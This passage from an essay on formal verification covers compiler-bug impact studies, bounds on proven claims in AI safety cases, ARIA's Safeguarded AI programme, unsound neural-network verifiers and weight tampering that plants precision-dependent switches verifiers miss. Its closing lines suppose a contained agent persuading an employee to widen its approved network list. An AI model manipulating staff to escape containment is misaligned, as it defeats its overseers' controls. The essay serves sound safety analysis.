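Finney describes a similar trial at British Aerospace, in which one team used each approach and neither did any proofs. Both teams built a filter that stops classified messages from reaching the wrong network. The engineer who wrote a formal specification asked the customer roughly 60 questions, compared with roughly 40 from the other engineer, and noticed an exceptional case that the requirements had left out. The conventional program handled this case wrongly but passed its own team's tests, and failed only when the testers ran the formal team's tests. If each team had tested only its own program, the comparison would have missed the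 fault.

The recent fuzzing of Keel and BCF's proof checker came closer to testing verification itself, because only one of the programs had a proof and both received the same inputs. But it too compared just one verified program with one unverified program.

### Bugs that rarely matter

Some defects cause failures far more often than others. Hatton cites data that Adams published in 1984, in which the average time before a defect caused a failure ranged from about 1.6 to 5,000 years. A defect at the short end of this range causes as many failures as about 3,000 defects at the long end. Removing one defect could therefore help a program's users more than removing most of the others.

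Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, measured the effects of 45 wrong-code bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers had found 27 of them and users had reported 10. Alive, a tool that tries to prove small compiler optimisations correct, had found the other 8.

For each bug, the team compiled 309 packages from Debian, a version of Linux, with the LLVM versions from just before and just after the fix. The packages contained more than 10 million lines of code in total. The team checked whether the compiler reached the faulty code, compared the compiled programs and ran each affected package's own tests. They also examined some of the differences by hand, looking for inputs that would make the two versions of a program behave differently.

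| How people found the bug | Bugs | Bugs that changed a compiled package | Failures in the packages' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 27 | 12 | 1 |
| User reports | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 0 |

For the 27 fuzzer-found bugs, the team made 8,284 pairs of builds. The two compiled packages differed in 477 pairs (about 6%), usually in a tiny fraction of their functions. Only one difference caused a test to fail, in the command-line program zsh. One loop-optimisation bug changed 202 packages without causing any test failure. In an extra experiment with the database SQLite, another bug made a test fail, but the compiler had mistranslated the test software, not the database.

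Bugs users reported were no more harmful to other programs than those found by fuzzers. The developers' severity labels were also poor predictors of harm. Bugs labelled serious enough to hold up a release changed 0.8% of builds, while those labelled normal changed 6%. Only four bugs had the more serious label, so this comparison is weak.

Six of the eight bugs found with Alive never affected a package, because only unusual arithmetic, such as calculations that overflow, triggered them. Proof attempts can therefore expose bugs that almost never cause trouble in practice. Many of the 144 bugs that seL4's team found during verification could be of this kind, so the count does not show how many failures the proof prevented.

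Marcozzi and colleagues may have underestimated the harm. Packages' tests miss many errors, and about 13% of the test runs could not take place because the test software crashed. The team did not study effects on security, where one rare error can be enough to cause harm. They also studied a mature compiler, whose users may already have reported the worst bugs. For safety-critical software, they recommend an intensively fuzzed compiler.

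### A study that could settle the question

A better study would use perhaps a dozen components of different kinds, such as a file parser, a scheduler and a network protocol. For each, several teams of similar skill would receive the same written requirements, language and budget. The organisers would decide by lot which teams had to verify their component and which could spend the same money on testing. The draw would prevent the best developers from ending up in one group, and the equal spending would show whether proof is a better use of the money. Other teams would build the component with neither proof nor extra testing, as a baseline.

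Every team would deliver a complete working system, including the shim, build scripts and compiler settings. A separate group would then search all the systems for bugs, spending the same number of hours on each. As in the lean-zip experiment, they would work from copies without proofs or documentation, so that the word "verified" could not influence them. The organisers would put known bugs into each copy to measure what share the searchers found in the shims and in the proven cores.

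The searchers would count all the bugs in each system, and the organisers would separately check the proof scripts and tools for added defects. The baseline teams' results would give an estimate of C, the number of core defects without verification, which nobody can observe when a verified core has no unverified version. The verified systems would give R, the number of defects left in the core, and A, the number of defects added. If verification only moves defects, the verified systems should have fewer bugs in the core, more elsewhere, and the same total as the baseline systems.

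The number of teams needed depends on what share of the defects the searchers find. Suppose complete systems average 8 defects without verification and 4 with it. If the searchers find 80% of the defects, about eight pairs of systems would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they find only 10%, the study would need about 59 pairs. These figures assume that all teams are equally good, so a real study would need more pairs.

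The organisers should also measure failures under realistic use, as the University of Maryland did with the badge readers, and run separate tests with inputs chosen by attackers. They could then ask every team to make the same changes to its system and repeat the search a year later. This would show whether teams keep their proofs up to date, and whether mistakes in a formal model that were harmless at first later let a bug through.

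An experiment in which dozens of teams verify software has always been too expensive to run. AI agents that write both code and proofs could make it affordable, but systems written by the same model would probably share many mistakes, so a hundred such systems might provide no more evidence than systems from a few independent teams.

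## What this means for a proven claim in an AI safety case

Suppose a company runs AI agents for many customers and claims in its safety case that no agent can read another customer's files. To support the claim, it proves a theorem about the program that serves the files. The proven part of the safety case then consists of the claim, the theorem and the assumptions that connect the theorem to the claim.

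### From a theorem to a claim

The theorem might state:

for every request, if the program returns a file, the access table lists that file under the customer named in the request.

This statement doesn't mention agents, disks or servers, so the company needs several assumptions to get from it to the claim. The access table must be right, agents must have no other route to the disk, and each request must name the customer who sent it. The rest of the trusted computing base, such as the compiler and the proof checker, must also work.

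The argument can fail in four ways. The implementation may not match the specification, the specification may not capture the claim, an assumption about the environment may be false, or a proof tool may be faulty. If the claim is false, at least one of these errors must have occurred. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so

P(claim false) ≤ P(implementation wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(environment assumption wrong) + P(tool wrong).

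This bound holds even if the errors are related, for example because one misunderstanding led to mistakes in both the code and the specification. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Source of error | Before proof | After proof |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Specification | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Environment assumption | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Proof tool | 0 | 0.005 |
| Bound on the chance that the claim is false | 0.13 | 0.086 |

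Before the proof, the company relies on testing, so errors in a proof tool can't affect it. The proof still leaves a small chance of an implementation error because the company might, for instance, install a different version from the one it proved.

The proof cuts the implementation term by 98% but the bound by only about a third, from 0.13 to 0.086. Even a perfect proof with flawless tools could not bring the bound below 0.08, the sum of the specification and environment terms. If the company then halved the specification term by careful review, the bound would fall by another 0.025, whereas eliminating all tool errors would lower it by only 0.005.

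Reducing the upper bound on a probability doesn't guarantee a lower risk, since the true probability could be anywhere below the bound. If the four errors are independent, though, the true probability falls from 12.5% to 8.4%, which is also a drop of about a third.

The table is also based on the assumption that the proof leaves the specification term unchanged. In practice, proof work can lower that term, as it did for the helicopter-landing program SHOLIS, or raise it, if developers weaken a specification to complete the proof.

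### Why a defect density is not a probability

Bug counts from verified software don't directly give values for these terms, even without the confounders that make defect densities hard to compare. The implementation term is the chance that the program has at least one defect that makes this particular claim false.

Suppose programs average 0.1 defects per thousand lines, including undiscovered ones. A 10,000-line program would then have one defect on average, and the Poisson distribution gives a 63% chance of at least one. But if only one defect in twenty could expose another customer's files, the expected number of such defects is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is about 5%.

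How many of the bugs matter depends on the claim. Most of the shim bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make a server crash or hang. They would count against a claim that a service stays available, but not necessarily against a claim that it keeps files private, because a crash alone doesn't reveal anyone's files.

Bev Littlewood, John Rushby, Robin Bloomfield and others have worked on a quantity that fits a safety case better, the probability that a program has no faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the formula

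P(failure on a demand) = P(failure on a demand, if faulty) × P(faulty).

A demand is an occasion when the software has to work. If there is a 10% chance that a program is faulty, and a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands, the overall chance of failure is one in 10,000 per demand, because software without faults never fails.

This approach also gets more out of tests that never fail. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a program is fault-free, and it then handles a million independent demands without a failure. Let y be the unknown chance that a faulty version would have survived those million demands. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the program survives another million is

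(0.9 + 0.1y²) / (0.9 + 0.1y).

This expression never falls below about 0.97 for any value of y. For another ten million demands, the minimum is about 0.93, and for any number it is at least 0.9. If the assessors had no confidence that the program was fault-free, the expression would reduce to y, which could be close to zero, so a million successes would guarantee almost nothing about the next million.

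The calculation assumes that future requests resemble past ones. This assumption fails if an AI company installs a new model that sends different requests, or if an attacker searches for the one request that causes a failure. The 90% minimum still holds in both cases, because fault-free software handles every request correctly. For security claims, the chance that no fault exists is therefore more useful than a low average failure rate.

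The 90% is the hard part to justify. Rushby and colleagues derive such confidence from the standards that developers follow, such as DO-178C for aircraft software, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. They proposed experiments to test the theory's predictions. A proof is a stronger reason to believe a program is fault-free, but only relative to its specification. For the customers' files, assessors would also have to include the other terms. With the invented numbers, their confidence that nothing in the argument is wrong would be at least 1 − 0.086, or about 91%.

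*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on assuring software in the age of AI, recommends judging software by how confident people can be that it fits its purpose. It advises engineers to combine evidence of varying rigour and choose the most cost-effective mix of techniques. If the company above followed this advice, it would probably spend its next month on the specification and environment, since it has already dealt with most of the implementation risk.

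### Access control, isolation and inference serving

The record of verified software is most relevant to an AI safety case when the claim concerns the ordinary software around a model. For example, a program that separates two customers' agents does much the same job as seL4, so evidence about seL4 is relevant to it.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for proofs of this kind. Its May call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, written largely by AI. The suggested targets include the software that runs AI models. An attacker who compromised that software could steal a model's weights, read other customers' prompts or alter the model's outputs.

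One of the funded projects is Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Donaldson, a team member, says it will build verified software for inference serving, which means running a language model for many users. Donaldson considers this an attractive target because its specification is unusually clean for such a large system. A language model computes its next token, a word or part of a word, as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The proof has to show that the fast serving software computes that function.

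The difficulty comes from optimisations. Continuous batching processes several users' requests together, adding new ones as others finish. Prefix caching saves the work done on the opening of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. A mistake in either could mix up two users' data. Unproven servers use the same optimisations, so these are the kind of implementation errors that a proof removes.

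ARIA acknowledges that a proof can leave errors in the specification, the list of expected attacks and the trusted computing base. It planned to hire an independent red team to look for these errors by trying to break into the systems. In each eight-week cycle, developers would build and prove for six weeks, the red team would attack for one, and the last week would be for reviewing the results. The red team could watch the development throughout, which should help it find false assumptions. A week without a successful attack would still be only modest evidence that no such errors remain, because a weak search can miss them.

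There is some precedent for systems surviving such attacks. According to ARIA, software from the US defence programme HACMS withstood intense red-teaming. The programme used formal methods to harden the control software of vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

A good proven claim can be narrow. One of the call's example targets is a program that decides which devices on a private network may connect to each other and gives them the necessary keys. The proof would show that only authorised devices can learn about or reach a given machine, including after someone revokes a device's access. It would assume that the encryption protocol is secure and that whoever issues identities has given them to the right people.

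ARIA also limits its claims to attacks that exploit the behaviour of code. It excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit wrong settings, tamper with suppliers or measure a device's physical emissions. It estimates that attacks on code account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Most of that cost would therefore remain even if all software were perfectly proven, unless the proofs freed defenders to work on the other attacks.

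The call also targets the proof tools. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find any soundness bug in a checker, so it invites teams to verify the checkers themselves. If ARIA is right, the small tool term in the table is too optimistic.

### Properties of neural networks

Engineers can also prove some facts about what a neural network computes. A common one is local robustness, which means that the network's label for a particular image stays the same under any change smaller than a set size, ε. A typical verifier calculates upper and lower limits for the network's outputs over all permitted changes. If the limits guarantee that the original label always scores highest, the property holds. If they are too loose to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

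Robustness has a precise specification, but it covers only small changes to the chosen images. A proof about a thousand photographs of road signs doesn't cover the next sign a car passes. The tools that verify robustness are also less reliable than the proof checkers used for CompCert and seL4.

Verifiers are hard to test on difficult problems because nobody knows the right answers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by training networks to contain known errors. They chose random inputs and trained each network to mislabel a particular point near some of them, while labelling other nearby points correctly. They then discarded every planted error that strong automated attacks could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and a verifier that declares any of these cases robust is wrong.

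Three of the four verifiers tested did so. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a faulty library. Some networks contain a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library treated the window as if it always moved by its own width, and gave wrong limits without warning when it moved by a different distance. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both verifiers declared all nine cases robust in one of their modes. Comparing the two verifiers' results would have missed the bug, because they agreed on the wrong answer. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases.

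In a 2023 competition, the third verifier, Marabou, reported that it had verified every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network. Others later found the result unsound because of problems with an external solver. On *SoundnessBench*, the same version of Marabou accepted 19 of 20 false claims about vision transformers. The 2024 version accepted no false claims about the networks it supported, and neither did the fourth verifier, PyRAT. Tests on most types of network exposed no bug in any tool.

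### Networks that round their numbers

A verifier without bugs can still give a misleading answer, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round them. A 32-bit floating-point number near one million can change only in steps of 1/16, so adding 0.01 to one million and then subtracting one million gives 0.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a robustness certifier that was itself formally verified. The certifier relies on a number L that limits how fast the gap between two labels' scores can shrink as the image changes. It declares an image robust if, for every rival label,

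gap between the scores > L × ε.

The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but its theorem assumes that the network makes none either. Murray found false certificates for all three of the image networks tested, but only for changes to the input of about two millionths or less, far below any size of practical interest. At the sizes normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search of ordinary test images found none.

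Murray then changed the networks as an attacker might. In the simplest one, which reads handwritten digits, Murray added a million to each value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding leaves errors about a million times larger than before. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two networks, which classify clothing and everyday objects, produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

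This resembles the bugs at the edges of verified software, where a correct proof relies on a false assumption about the environment. Murray's remedy is to account for rounding error in the proof. A new check requires a larger gap between the scores to allow for the worst possible error, and Murray proved the underlying theory in the prover Rocq. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. However, the certifier that performs the check is an unverified Python program, so the proof still doesn't cover everything a certificate depends on.

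An attacker can also make a network behave differently on different computers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with neurons that calculate sums such as

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The neuron computes 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so its output shows which one the computer is using. With this hidden switch, a network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers tested on such networks failed to detect the switch.

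Rounding also depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Another of the team's networks was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% accurate when the same processor and library handled them one at a time. All the verifiers caught that version, but they all missed a subtler one, which none of the tested computers triggered. Keystone may face the harmless form of this problem, because batching can change the order of additions. Its specification would then have to state how far the fast program's output may differ from the exact function.

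These attacks require control over the network's weights. A company that trained its own network and protected the weights would be at less risk than one that downloaded a network from a stranger. Murray's results for ordinary networks suggest that accidental rounding errors rarely matter at practical sizes of ε, though the results cover only three small networks.

Verifying the network's actual code, including every rounding step, would close the gap. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests this by converting networks to plain C and running general software verifiers on them. The approach works in principle, but even the most successful tools failed on a large majority of the problems.

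### The 2026 verification competition

The most recent broad test comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The results of six of the 13 tools show how widely they differed:

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
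|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate is an unfinished tool by a single developer, so its total is weak evidence about the field. Vibecheck, which came second overall, is "vibe-coded", meaning its developers built it largely by instructing an AI.

The last column combines two kinds of error. A tool may wrongly declare a property proven, which is dangerous, or report a violation without a valid counterexample, which is mostly a nuisance. The true number of dangerous errors may be higher than the number counted, because the organisers can show that a "proven" result is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample, and *SoundnessBench* shows that counterexamples can be very hard to find.

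In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the counterexample could not count against another tool's proof.

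Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Coq and Lean already work this way. Until network verifiers do too, a safety case that relies on one should include a larger tool term than a case that relies on an established proof checker.

### Claims that an AI system causes no harm

The software record is least useful for a claim such as "this system causes no harm", because people disagree about what the specification should be. One assessor may consider a genuine photograph with a misleading caption harmful, while another considers it acceptable. They would then estimate different chances that the claim is false, even if they agreed on every fact about the system.

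Suppose they settle on 0.5 for the specification term and 0.3 for the environment, and keep the other invented numbers. The bound before proof is 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.85. After proof it is 0.806, about 5% lower.

Some researchers nevertheless hope to prove claims of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In one example, a machine that makes DNA would need a proof that the risk of harmful uses was below a set limit before it made a sequence.

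Critics reply that nobody can write the world model. A model would need to capture much of human biology to predict a new virus's effects on people from its genes. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell, while a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the biology that such proposals require "wildly past the state of the art". Critics also point out that a customer can't easily confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

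Advocates answer the first objection by arguing that a proof doesn't need an exact simulation if the model overestimates the danger, since the machine can reject every sequence it can't prove safe. They also argue that engineers should design new systems to be provable instead of trying to verify existing ones. But if the model captures little biology, the machine may have to reject almost everything, including most medicines. A useful guarantee would still need a model good enough to separate dangerous sequences from harmless ones.

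The largest attempt to carry out the proposal has since changed direction. Dalrymple launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, now backed by £59 million. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of its first call in 2024, describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The hope was for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

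ARIA later cancelled the part of the programme that would have given a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for such a system, according to its list of funded projects. It also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple moved from running the programme to advising it.

On the programme's current web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not say that the world models proved too difficult to build. The programme had set out to show a safer way to deploy AI than giving the public general access to a model. It had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA now calls falsified. ARIA's "conviction in the vision" remains unchanged, and it still lists energy grids and clinical trials among the areas where it might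 demonstrate its tools.

In practice, the two sides now support much of the same work. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including Keystone. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but objects that such software is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

One aim of the new projects, containing AI agents, illustrates the disagreement. A proof might establish that an agent can send data only to computers on an approved list. That would be a useful proven claim, with a specification short enough for people to check. But an agent could still persuade an employee to add a computer to the list, and the rest of the safety case would have to address that risk.
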